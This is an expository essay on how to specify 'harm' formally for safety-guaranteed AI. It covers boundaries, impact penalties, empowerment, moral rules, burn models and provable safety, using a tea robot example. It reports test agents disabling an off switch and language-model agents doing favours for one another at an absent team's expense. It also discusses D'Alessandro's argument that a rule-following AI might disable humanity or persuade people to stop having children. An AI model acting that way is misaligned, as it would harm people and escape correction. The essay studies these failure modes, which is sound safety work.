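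Dalrymple expects to find a property Q that is weaker than the whole of ethics but strong enough to imply that the AI doesn't kill everyone. He also wants Q to guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. That requirement brings back a baseline, as does a footnote that scores only the difference the AI's own actions make to the features while it is building planetary-scale infrastructure. Dalrymple has since marked the post as largely outdated by his later research programme. The post doesn't give a full list of features, but it names the boundaries of living things as a candidate for the core of one.

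### Boundaries and infiltration

The mathematics of this candidate comes from Andrew Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he divides the state of the world at time t into four parts:

- V, the viscera, which is the inside of the living system;
- A, the active boundary, which the inside mainly controls (its actions);
- P, the passive boundary, which the outside mainly controls (its perceptions);
- E, the environment, which is everything else.

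Critch calls a boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside, so that someone who knows the state of the inside and the boundary can't predict the inside's next state any better by also looking at the environment. The blanket is directed because influence goes out through one part of the boundary, A, and comes in through another, P. It is approximate because real boundaries leak. Critch also requires that the inside and the boundary together make decisions that maintain this arrangement, which excludes objects like a thermos flask.

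He measures the inward leak, or infiltration, as a flow of information:

Infil = Agg I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ ).

Here I(X; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the values from all time steps, for instance by averaging them. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures the information that leaks out of the viscera without going through A.

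In a two-state example, Eₜ is 1 if a cup is tipping over a resident's hand and 0 if it isn't. Both values are equally likely, and nothing about the resident or her senses predicts which one occurs. Vₜ₊₁ is 1 if the tissue in her hand is damaged a moment later and 0 otherwise.

- If the tea misses her and she only sees it fall, Eₜ affects her perceptions but not her tissue. Infiltration is 0 bits.
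- If the tea always hits her, Vₜ₊₁ equals Eₜ, and infiltration is 1 bit.
- If a thick sleeve stops the tea half the time, the chance of damage is one quarter. Uncertainty about the damage is 0.81 bits before anyone looks at the cup and 0.5 bits on average afterwards, so infiltration is 0.31 bits.

Infiltration depends on the probability of the accident as well as the injury. If the cup tips once in 1,000 deliveries and scalds her every time it tips, infiltration is about 0.011 bits. If it tips at every delivery, infiltration is 0 because observing the cup gives us no new information, so a robot that always scalded everyone would get a perfect score. An engineer could avoid this by calculating what would happen if a coin toss set Eₜ, but would then have to choose which interventions to consider and the probability of each.

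The result also depends on where the modeller draws the surface. If the skin belongs to P and the time steps are very short, the heat reaches the skin first and the deeper tissue later. All of the heat's influence passes through P, so infiltration is again 0. The rest of Critch's definition doesn't help much with scalds. It ties a living system's survival to a rule that predicts the system's behaviour from V, A and P. A fatal injury would make that rule fail, but a blister would hardly affect it.

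### The surgeon, the tumour and the glass of wine

In the online exchange *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says his ultimate goal is formal injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He takes these three categories from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. Exclusion is a risk if an AI system predicts people so well that it plans around them as it would around the weather. Boundaries might identify the humans in the system's world model, so that a specification could treat them as players with their own choices. Dalrymple agrees that boundaries don't cover all of safety and that clean air and water, for example, would need separate clauses.

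A strict rule against crossing boundaries would forbid an operation to remove a tumour, because the surgeon's knife goes through the skin just as a mugger's would. Dalrymple worries that an overzealous protector would stop the surgeon. The rule would also let the patient die of the tumour, which has grown from the patient's own cells, inside the boundary. Dalrymple accepts that a boundary rule would probably protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer.

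Limits on infiltration also handle small exposures poorly. A comment on the exchange asks whether the carbon dioxide in someone's breath violates the boundaries of people nearby, and whether a little ethanol does, or a lot. Breathing in a shared room slightly changes everyone's blood, so a limit of zero would forbid sharing rooms. A higher limit doesn't solve the problem, because bits don't measure dose. If a resident's glass is equally likely to contain wine or grape juice, and her blood reliably shows which, infiltration is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit if poison replaces the wine. The line between a little alcohol and too much therefore has to come from toxicology.

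The proposed repair is to allow boundary crossings that have consent. Critch describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision-making intact and Bailey then opens up, Bailey's boundary has been crossed but not violated. A surgical patient who signs a consent form does something similar. Dalrymple calls rules of this kind "boundary protocols" and thinks they would be strictly better than plain boundaries, but he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics. Part of the difficulty is that following one's own decision rule isn't always consent. For example, a resident with dementia who reaches for a cup at 80 °C is following her own decision rule, but she isn't consenting to be burned.

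### Penalties for changing the world

A second family of stand-ins limits how much an agent changes its surroundings. Researchers developed these impact measures for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent the total reward

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁),

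where r is the reward for the task, s′ is a comparison state, d measures how far the actual state s has departed from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

One simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the comparison state. But breaking one vase makes a return impossible, so the penalty is already at its maximum and the agent has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

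d(sₜ ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′ₜ ; s) − R(sₜ ; s), 0 ).

The sum runs over every state s in the set S. R(x ; y) is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there from x. Otherwise, it can decrease with the number of steps needed. If a world has ten states and a spill makes four of them permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.4 when there is no discount for distance.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ, which can be quite arbitrary. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, discounted over time, that the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Then

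Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |,

and the agent maximises R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Turner and colleagues reason that goals overlap. Spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that keeps many arbitrary goals attainable will probably keep the right one attainable too. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent a side effect. With λ above 1, however, the agent never finished its task by reaching the goal square, because that ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable.

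Both formulas treat a scald like any other change. Relative reachability weights all states equally, so losing the ability to return to a state where a resident is unhurt counts the same as losing the ability to return to one where a mug has its handle. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, which would reintroduce the ethical judgement.

### What the agent's world is compared with

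The choice of comparison state can reverse an agent's behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tested three choices. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk past. In the other, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With relative reachability, discounted for distance, the results were:

| Comparison state | Sushi | Vase |
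|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent takes the sushi off the belt | The agent saves the vase |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent leaves the sushi alone | The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts it back to break |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent leaves the sushi alone | The agent saves the vase |

When effects are measured against the starting state, eating counts as an irreversible loss, so the agent prevents it. When they are measured against a world in which the agent never acted, an intact vase counts as a deviation, so the agent undoes that deviation once it has the reward. Similarly, the tea robot would try to stop the resident from drinking the tea under the first comparison, and under the second it might deliver the cup and then take it away.

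Comparing each action with a moment of inaction avoids both mistakes but leads to others. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the designer has to simulate what follows to detect any damage. Inaction can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the penalty for spilling it is zero. Similarly, if "doing nothing" means that the tea robot's motors go limp, the tray falls anyway, and the robot gets no penalty for spilling the tea. Definitions of harm have similar problems with the choice of baseline.

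The designer must also decide whether to penalize only losses in what an agent can reach or achieve, or gains too. In a test with an off switch, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch when their effects were compared with never having acted, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. But penalizing every change also discourages improvements.

Calculating relative reachability exactly means comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside toy worlds. Recent work has applied the idea to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and adjust the weight of the penalty during use to keep violations near a chosen rate. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at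 the expense of an absent team. A penalty cut the share of harmful outcomes among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty applied directly to harming the absent team, so someone had to define harm beforehand.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and checks each action against what the user authorised, rather than using a general measure of impact. Eleven leading models caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Authorisation is much easier to check than impact, but someone has to specify what is authorised for every task.

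### Empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from the difficulty of the word "harm". A robot perceives a different world from ours, and even human lawyers argue about what the word covers. They therefore replace Asimov's wording with a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses:

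Empowerment = max I( Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ ),

where the A's are the next n actions, S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. When every action has a certain outcome, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. A resident who could be in any of eight places a few minutes from now has 3 bits. If the robot parks in a doorway and cuts off four of them, she has 2.

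Salge and Polani apply the empowerment measure from several perspectives. A robot that maintains its own empowerment tends to preserve itself, and one that maintains a person's empowerment tends to protect that person. An empowered agent needn't use all its options. In their example, an agent may like to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but it doesn't jump because breaking its parts would leave it with fewer options.

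Loss of empowerment captures much of what people mean by serious harm. Death reduces empowerment to zero, and a broken hip, a locked door or a pair of handcuffs lowers it, so designers don't have to list each of these harms. Salge and Polani don't present empowerment as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and it misses pain that leaves a person's abilities intact. For example, a resident with a scalded forearm can still go everywhere she could before. More empowerment also isn't always better. A kettle within a toddler's reach increases what the toddler can bring about, but the toddler could be scalded.

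Empowerment also doesn't account for which options a person has. Krakovna and colleagues note that it could stay the same if an agent destroyed one reachable state and created another. For example, a robot could block the way to the garden and open up a storeroom of the same size. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. They also mention an earlier proposal to prevent side effects by keeping an AI agent's own empowerment low, whereas Salge and Polani want a robot to keep its empowerment high to preserve itself.

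A specification based on empowerment also has to define whose empowerment counts, because increasing one person's can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests an assistant trained to increase one user's empowerment in grid worlds that also contain a bystander. It measures the influence people actually had instead of the maximum they could have. The assistant could move boxes that blocked people's paths. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds. This loss can occur even when a reachability measure doesn't change, because the same states of the bystander's surroundings may still be reachable, but no longer through the bystander's own actions. In the care home, a robot that clears the corridor for its user might push the chairs in front of somebody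 else's door.

### Moral rules against harm

If physical stand-ins let too much through, one alternative is to give an AI system moral rules that forbid harm. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a powerful system could follow such rules and still be dangerous. Deontological theories judge acts by duties and prohibitions, not just by how good the consequences are. Many of them include a harm-benefit asymmetry, which says that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone to the same degree. A large harm penalty λ, as in the formula of Richens and colleagues, expresses a similar view. D’Alessandro draws a disturbing conclusion from it:

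1. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. By the asymmetry, a harmful act is permissible only if its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Having children is therefore impermissible.

A system that believed this might refuse to help or switch itself off. But many deontologists think agents should also prevent their own future wrongs. If the system expected people to use it to create 10²³ or more new beings, it might regard disabling the 10¹⁰ people alive today as the smaller violation. Or it might persuade people to stop having children, which would break no rule, and it could be superhumanly good at persuading them.

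Other deontological theories have the same problem. A rule against ever imposing serious harm without consent runs into it because nobody can consent to being born. Some theories don't add up harms across people, and one version settles hard choices by tossing a coin weighted by the numbers affected. If the choice were between human extinction and the death of half of humanity, this method would result in extinction one time in three.

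Adding an absolute ban on catastrophic harm wouldn't help, D'Alessandro argues, because it would forbid almost everything, like a strict "never" for the tea robot. A ban on acts above some probability of harm avoids this, but it doesn't rank forbidden acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and another everyone. Weakening the asymmetry, for example by giving harms only twice the weight of benefits, might make having children permissible, but the closer the two weights are, the more the theory resembles the consequentialism it was meant to replace. Under theories built on self-ownership, creating someone needn't count as using them, but D'Alessandro doubts that these theories could stop a hobbyist from making a deadly virus in a garage.

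The philosophers Mogensen and MacAskill make a related argument, to which there is a better answer. They point out that nearly any action changes who will be conceived, and so helps to cause every harm in those people's lives. This seems to oblige deontologists to do as little as possible. Unruh replies that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour doesn't raise anyone's prior risk of harm, and D'Alessandro agrees.

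D'Alessandro's argument shows that a danger is possible, not how likely it is. Many people would reject the fourth step, and most who accepted it would take the conclusion as a sign that an earlier step was wrong. He answers that we can't rely on an AI system to have that common sense. The argument also applies to physical stand-ins that only count violations. A world without people has no human boundaries to cross, so it would perfectly satisfy a rule against crossing them.

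### Too permissive and too strict

Under the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, a property may forbid some harmless things as long as a useful policy remains possible, but it must not permit a catastrophe. The table applies both tests to the care home. For the two impact measures, "permits" means the penalty is small or zero, and "forbids" means it is large enough to deter the robot.

| Stand-in | Permits, though a person would call it harm | Forbids, though a person would allow it |
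|---|---|---|
| No infiltration across a resident's boundary | Ignoring a stroke that starts inside her brain | Giving her the flu jab she asked for |
| Relative reachability | A painful burn that heals completely | Breaking eggs for her birthday cake |
| Attainable utility preservation | Humiliating her in a way that affects no auxiliary goal | Building a ramp that opens up the garden |
| Keeping the user's empowerment high | Hurting her without disabling her, or trapping her neighbour | Putting her broken wrist in a cast, if the measure looks only a few hours ahead |

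Requiring an action to pass all four tests would permit less harm, but it would also forbid everything that any one of them forbids. For the tea robot, a much narrower rule is enough, such as one that no liquid hot enough to scald may touch anyone's skin. That rule forbids almost nothing a resident would want, but a robot could satisfy it by never bringing her a drink.

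## Building models that link physics to human concepts

A rule against letting scalding liquid touch anyone's skin doesn't specify what temperature scalds. That temperature depends on how long the liquid stays on the skin and how thick the skin is, so an engineer needs a model that connects the liquid in the cup to the injury. Such a model exists for burns and consists of four calculations, each of which starts from the result of the one before.

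### From hot tea to a burn

*Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing* (Log, 2017) calculates what happens when people spill tea or coffee on their laps, starting with the temperature of the wet clothing. If water at 85 °C soaks into cotton at 30 °C, both end up at 80.9 °C, because the cotton gains as much heat as the water loses.

The second calculation follows the heat into the skin. It uses the Pennes bioheat equation, which for a depth x below the surface is

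ρc ∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂x² + w c_b (Tₐ − T) + q.

The left side is the rate at which a thin slice of tissue takes up heat, where T is its temperature, ρ its density and c its specific heat. The first term on the right is the heat flowing in from neighbouring slices, which depends on the conductivity k. The second is the heat blood brings in or carries away, where Tₐ is the temperature of arterial blood, w the blood flow and c_b the specific heat of blood. The last, q, is the heat the tissue produces. A computer solves the equation in small steps of time and depth. The most important depth is that of the basal layer, the lowest layer of the epidermis, which Log places 50 micrometres below the surface of the thigh.

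The third calculation turns the temperature of the basal layer over time into an amount of damage, the Henriques damage integral:

Ω = ∫ P exp(−E / RT) dt.

Here T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, R is the gas constant, and the integral covers the time the tissue spends above about 44 °C, where injury begins. The formula comes from chemistry, where molecules react only if they have at least the activation energy E. The exponential is the share of molecules that do, and the rate constant P sets how fast those react. Near 50 °C, one extra degree roughly doubles the rate of damage.

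The last calculation sorts the damage into classes of burn. Log uses Ω = 0.53 as the limit for a superficial burn, which stays within the epidermis, and Ω = 1 for a superficial partial-thickness burn, which reaches the outer dermis and leaves little or no scar. The deepest burns need a skin graft. The meaning of Ω = 1 varies between authors. *Damage integral and other predictive formulas for nonisothermal heating during laser exposure* (Ahmed, Noojin and Denton, 2022) recounts that Henriques took it to mean that the basal layer was completely dead. By Log's definition, about 37% of the cells are still undamaged at Ω = 1.

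For an 85 °C tea spill that just soaks the fabric, Log obtained Ω = 0.973, slightly below the limit for a partial-thickness burn. The result was 0.227 at 80 °C, which is no burn on this scale, and 4.267 at 90 °C. Removing the wet cloth after 2.5 seconds cut the 85 °C result to 0.475. The result also depended on skin thickness, with 1.209 for an epidermis of 40 micrometres and 0.542 for one of 80 micrometres. Torvi (2005) warns that small differences in skin temperature can produce deceptively large differences in predicted burns. Log's values are minimums, because a real spill usually brings more tea than the cloth can hold.

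Log gives the activation energy as 6.28 × 10⁸ joules per mole, but the unit should be joules per kilomole. The printed value is a thousand times too large and would make the model predict that boiling tea never burns anyone.

### Checking the damage formula by hand

The published constants are P = 3.1 × 10⁹⁸ per second and E = 150,000 calories per mole. With R rounded to 2 calories per mole and kelvin, E/R is 75,000 K. If the tissue stays at one temperature, the integral becomes a simple product, and Ω reaches 1 after

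t = (1/P) exp(75,000 / T).

At 50 °C, T is 323.15 K and the exponent is 232.09. The natural logarithm of P is 226.78, so t = exp(5.31), or about 200 seconds. The table compares this result and two others with the experiments in *Studies of Thermal Injury*, in which Moritz and Henriques (1947) exposed the skin of pigs and human volunteers to hot water. The measured time for 50 °C comes from a US Consumer Product Safety Commission chart based on their work and reprinted in the bulletin *Burn Rate*.

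| Temperature | Calculated time to injury | Measured time to injury |
|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 3.4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 56 °C | 2.9 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 60 °C | 0.19 seconds | 5 seconds |

At 60 °C the calculated time is too short by a factor of about 26. One reason is that tissue takes time to warm up. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the basal layer took 20 seconds to reach the surface temperature, but the calculation treats it as hot from the first instant. Henriques made the same simplification when he fitted the constants, and he used only the data below 55 °C.

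Palla's *A Heat Transfer Analysis of Scald Injury* (1981) modeled the skin's warming and also its cooling after the water is gone. The cooling period accounted for about a fifth of the damage. The original constants still fitted short exposures badly. Most scalds last less than five seconds, so these constants are least reliable for the accidents a tea robot is likely to cause. Palla adopted a correction by a colleague, Wu, that makes the activation energy depend on temperature above 53 °C, and the model then agreed well with the measurements. The corrected model also predicts that skin might tolerate boiling water for up to 0.2 seconds, but Palla checked it only against exposures of one second or longer.

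### Which links come from physics

| Link | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Spill → temperature of the cloth | Conservation of energy, with measured heat capacities |
| Cloth → temperature of the tissue | Conservation of energy and the law of heat conduction, with a simplified treatment of blood and measured properties of skin |
| Temperature of the tissue → Ω | A formula from chemistry, with constants fitted to burns |
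| Ω → class of burn | Cut-offs chosen to match observed injuries |
| Class of burn → "harm" | A judgement that needs a baseline |

The first two links come from physics, but they depend on quantities that vary from person to person. Palla found that published values differed by at least a factor of two for the conductivity of skin and by a factor of 70 for blood flow. Combining the extreme values changed the temperature that causes injury by up to 40 °C for a contact of 0.1 seconds, but by less than 5 °C for contacts of five seconds or more.

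Nobody has derived the damage constants from the chemistry of skin. That would require knowing the activation energy of every kind of molecule involved, and skin proteins differ greatly in how much heat they withstand. The classes of burn are also not fully distinct. In the pig experiments reported in *Development of a Consistent and Reproducible Porcine Scald Burn Model*, damage from moderate scalds declined gradually with depth, with no clear line between dead and living tissue.

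The last link, from burn to harm, depends on how harm is defined, not on physics. Deciding whether a superficial burn counts as harm, and compared with what, requires choices like those in the definitions by Beckers and colleagues and by Richens and colleagues. The burn model makes these choices easier because a blister that heals without a scar is easier to discuss than a temperature curve.

### Coarse models that leave nothing out

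The heat equation describes one patch of skin. To prove something about a whole delivery, an engineer needs a coarser model with far fewer states, and that model should be a sound abstraction of the detailed one. Let X be the set of detailed states and F(x) the set of states that can follow x. Let A be the set of coarse states, α(x) the coarse state to which x belongs, and G(a) the set of coarse states that can follow a. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if, for every x in X,

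x′ ∈ F(x) implies α(x′) ∈ G(α(x)).

Every step in the detailed model then has a matching step in the coarse one, so every detailed trajectory has a matching coarse trajectory. If no coarse trajectory reaches a forbidden state, no detailed one does either. Dalrymple and colleagues define a version for models with probabilities, f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g, where f is the detailed dynamics, g is the coarse dynamics and a is the relation between the two sets of states. Read from left to right, it requires that any result of taking a detailed step and then translating is also allowed by translating first and then taking a coarse step.

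Suppose that every minute, tea in an open cup loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and that of the room, which is 20 °C. Tea at temperature T is then at 0.9T + 2 a minute later. Three coarse states are enough to describe it:

| Coarse state | Temperature a minute later | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Hot: above 65 °C, up to 100 °C | Above 60.5 °C, up to 92 °C | Hot, Warm |
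| Warm: above 50 °C, up to 65 °C | Above 47 °C, up to 60.5 °C | Warm, Cool |
| Cool: from 20 °C to 50 °C | From 20 °C to 47 °C | Cool |

The robot waits in the kitchen until the tea is Cool and then delivers it. In the coarse model, only Cool can follow Cool, so the tea never becomes Hot again. This short proof covers every possible starting temperature. But the coarse model loses information. In the detailed model, boiling tea is Cool after ten minutes, while the coarse model allows tea to stay Hot forever, so an engineer couldn't use it to prove that the robot ever delivers the tea.

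Another resident might top up a half-full cup of tea at 50 °C with an equal amount at 90 °C from a pot. The mixture would be at 70 °C, so Hot can follow Cool, but the table doesn't list this change. The proof is still logically correct and a verifier would accept it, yet someone may now be drinking tea at 70 °C. The proof relies on a complete list of the states that can follow Cool, so with even one missing, it no longer shows that the tea is safe. Once the engineer adds the missing entry, the proof fails, which is a good reason to fit a lid or measure the temperature again at the handover.

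Approximate causal abstraction uses a different standard. To test a coarse causal model, a researcher intervenes in the detailed model and translates the result into coarse terms, makes the matching intervention in the coarse model, and measures the difference between the two results. If the researcher averages these differences and residents top up only one cup in 1,000, the model without top-ups is an excellent approximation, even though the proof based on it is false. If the researcher instead takes the largest difference over all interventions, and topping up is one of them, the model does badly by this standard too.

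A sound abstraction can also be a poor predictor. A model in which any state may follow any other is always sound, but nobody could prove anything useful with it. The hand calculation for burns is more useful. It assumes the tissue is as hot as the water, so at 60 °C it predicts injury far too early. This error is on the safe side because the water can't make the tissue any hotter than that. If the damage constants can be trusted, an engineer who allows for damage during cooling could use the calculation to prove that a brief contact is harmless.

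### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, like specifications, by how much safety they would provide if somebody built them successfully.

| Level | World model | For the tea robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | The robot learns from recordings of past deliveries |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts what the cameras will show next |
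| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made | The system proposes many models of spills and burns, and engineers check that it takes Log's seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Burn specialists and engineers check every equation and constant |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | The proof covers everything from molecules to blisters |
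| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The controller never commands a speed above half a metre per second, whatever happens |

The burn model could reach level 3. Its heat-flow part might reach level 4, but the damage integral can't as long as its constants are fitted to data. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because engineers usually justify such models by measurement, not by proof from fundamental physics. One system can mix levels, with stricter models for the sensors and looser ones for social life.

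People probably won't be able to write accurate models of systems as complex as an economy or an ecosystem by hand. One proposal is to have language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which experts can read and correct. Another is to infer a probability distribution over theories from data. Exact inference would take too much computation, so this approach would rely on approximations that improve with more computing time.

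Learned world models have problems that don't show up in their average accuracy. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how small errors build up when a model predicts many steps ahead. Planning makes this worse because a planner tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose ten routes through the care home are equally risky and the model's estimates scatter around the true risk. The planner takes the route with the lowest estimate, which is probably an underestimate.

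A learned model may also drop information that matters only for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the system needs to know to act safely. For example, a model trained to predict whether cups arrive might treat tea at 45 °C and tea at 90 °C as the same state, since both arrive equally often. Mistakes can also be hard to notice in models that generate video, because a realistic video of a cup sliding across a tray may still get the physics wrong.

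### People and unknown odds

A world model for a care home has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which includes a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must check that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

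For the tea robot, the set of resident behaviours might contain sitting still, reaching for the cup and knocking it away, with a limit on how fast a hand can move. The engineer doesn't need to know why a resident would do these things. If the set also includes taking the cup and pouring it over another resident, no robot that serves hot tea can pass. If the engineer leaves this behaviour out, the proof doesn't cover it.

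A model can use a set of probability distributions when the odds are only partly known. Suppose the tray slips in 1 of every 10,000 deliveries, and a confused resident lunges for the cup in an unknown share of deliveries, between zero and 1 in 1,000. If half of the lunges cause a spill and every spill lands on somebody, the probability of a delivery without a spill is between about 0.9994 and 0.9999. A care home that accepts only probabilities above 0.9995 must reject the robot, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst distribution in the set. An engineer who used the midpoint of the unknown share instead would calculate 0.99965 and approve the robot.

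### From quantum chemistry to strawberries

The post that introduced the deontic sufficiency hypothesis also contains a scientific sufficiency hypothesis. With it, davidad proposes that it is feasible to train a world model that:

- only describes and predicts, without saying what is good;
- represents uncertainty with sets of distributions;
- covers the important dynamics accurately enough to end the period in which AI could cause a catastrophe;
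- is understood by a group of people as well as they understand existing science.

A comment on the post illustrates the plan with an example. An AI system must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and do nothing else of consequence. People would first build a model with many levels, from quantum chemistry at the bottom to strawberries and plates at the top. They would treat it as a set of models that they hope contains one close to reality. The system would then need a proof that its policy is very likely to succeed in all of these models.

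The set of models has to be wide enough that, for any harmful policy, at least one model reveals the harm. But if the set includes every bizarre event physics permits, such as all the heat in a room gathering in one strawberry, no policy will pass. The comment's author thinks choosing this set is much of the plan's difficulty, and reports that Dalrymple agreed a small working example should be possible. A sympathetic reviewer later complained that two years had gone by without one.

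Other critics doubt that anyone could build a good enough model of the world with realistic resources. One asked whether a model that includes computers would have to know every undiscovered security flaw in their software. Dalrymple and colleagues counter that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a planner needs accurate predictions for the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong.

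A model with many levels also needs a language that can express all of them. In the tea robot example, the controller works in discrete steps, heat flows continuously, the tray slips at random and the residents' behavior is nondeterministic. Engineers describe these with separate languages, including differential equations and Markov processes. The goal of the theory strand of Ammann's thesis is a common foundation for expressing and combining these languages. It would drop the usual requirements that a model have finitely many states or only one type of dynamics, and would handle both known odds and Knightian uncertainty.

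The programme bases this on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by the relations between them. It plans to produce a reference definition of the languages, with exact meanings, rules for joining models and support for tracking changes. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which most of today's databases are based on. A common language would let engineers state exactly how the levels of the burn model connect, but it wouldn't supply the damage constants.

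### Proofs down to the hardware

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want proofs to cover the machines themselves. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) argues that the laws of physics must make it impossible, not just difficult, for a superintelligent opponent to cause harm, because even an arbitrarily clever opponent can't break those laws.

The two propose building systems from layers of components. The bottom layer is secure hardware that acts only if a built-in formal rule is met. Each program carries a proof that it satisfies its specification, and the hardware checks the proof before running the program. Further rules limit how anyone may change the rules below them. In the tea robot, the motor controller might refuse any command that lacks a proof that the cup will stay upright.

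The arrangement relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A powerful, untrusted AI system can search for the program and the proof, while people only have to trust the checker. Tegmark mentions a proof checker that is only 350 lines of Python. He also suggests extracting what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as an ordinary program. In a small demonstration, he and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically converted it into a Python program and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data.

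One critic of the approach accepts that such methods can show that a program does what its owner wants, but argues that it is much harder to show that the program won't damage something else. For example, it might send a database server on another continent a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of that server and of everything else the program could affect. Similarly, a proof that the motor controller keeps the cup upright doesn't rule out the resident tripping over the robot's base.

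### Can physics carry the stack?

A level 4 world model needs a foundation in physics, and Omohundro argues that one already exists. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who holds that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, covers everything in ordinary human experience. The claim excludes extreme conditions, such as black holes and the early universe, and energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, so tea and skin are well within the range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification could require the system to stay within conditions where the theories are known to be accurate. They add that even perfect physical laws aren't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, for example, because that also depends on what human cells are like.

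A critic replied that nobody derives everyday phenomena from these laws. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and they choose them using measurements at the higher level. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze would not know how it freezes under pressure. The critic added that the theory could even be wrong about turbulence without anyone noticing, because no computer can work out what it predicts.

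A defender of Omohundro's position on physics answered that physicists know what each approximation leaves out and why it is small. They can calculate the mass of the proton from the theory of quarks. The same approach takes too much computing power for the oxygen nucleus, so they switch to a model made of protons and neutrons. They can also simulate molecules from nuclei and electrons without adjusting any numbers to fit the answer. For decades, the standard method always underestimated an important property of semiconductors, and everyone in the field knew it, which suggests that researchers weren't quietly tuning their calculations.

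This defender argued only that an unlimited computer would get the freezing point of water right, and agreed that the critic was probably right about formal verification. Even if all the physics is correct, a level 4 model needs a proof for every step from one level to the next, and good reasons to think that an omitted effect is small are not a proof.

Omohundro points out that proofs don't always require a simulation. For a weight on a spring, the equation m d²x/dt² = −kx implies that the energy ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, where v is the speed. The weight can therefore never move further from the centre than √(2 × energy / k). Similarly, if nothing adds heat to tea, it can't get hotter than it was at the start, whatever its exact rate of cooling.

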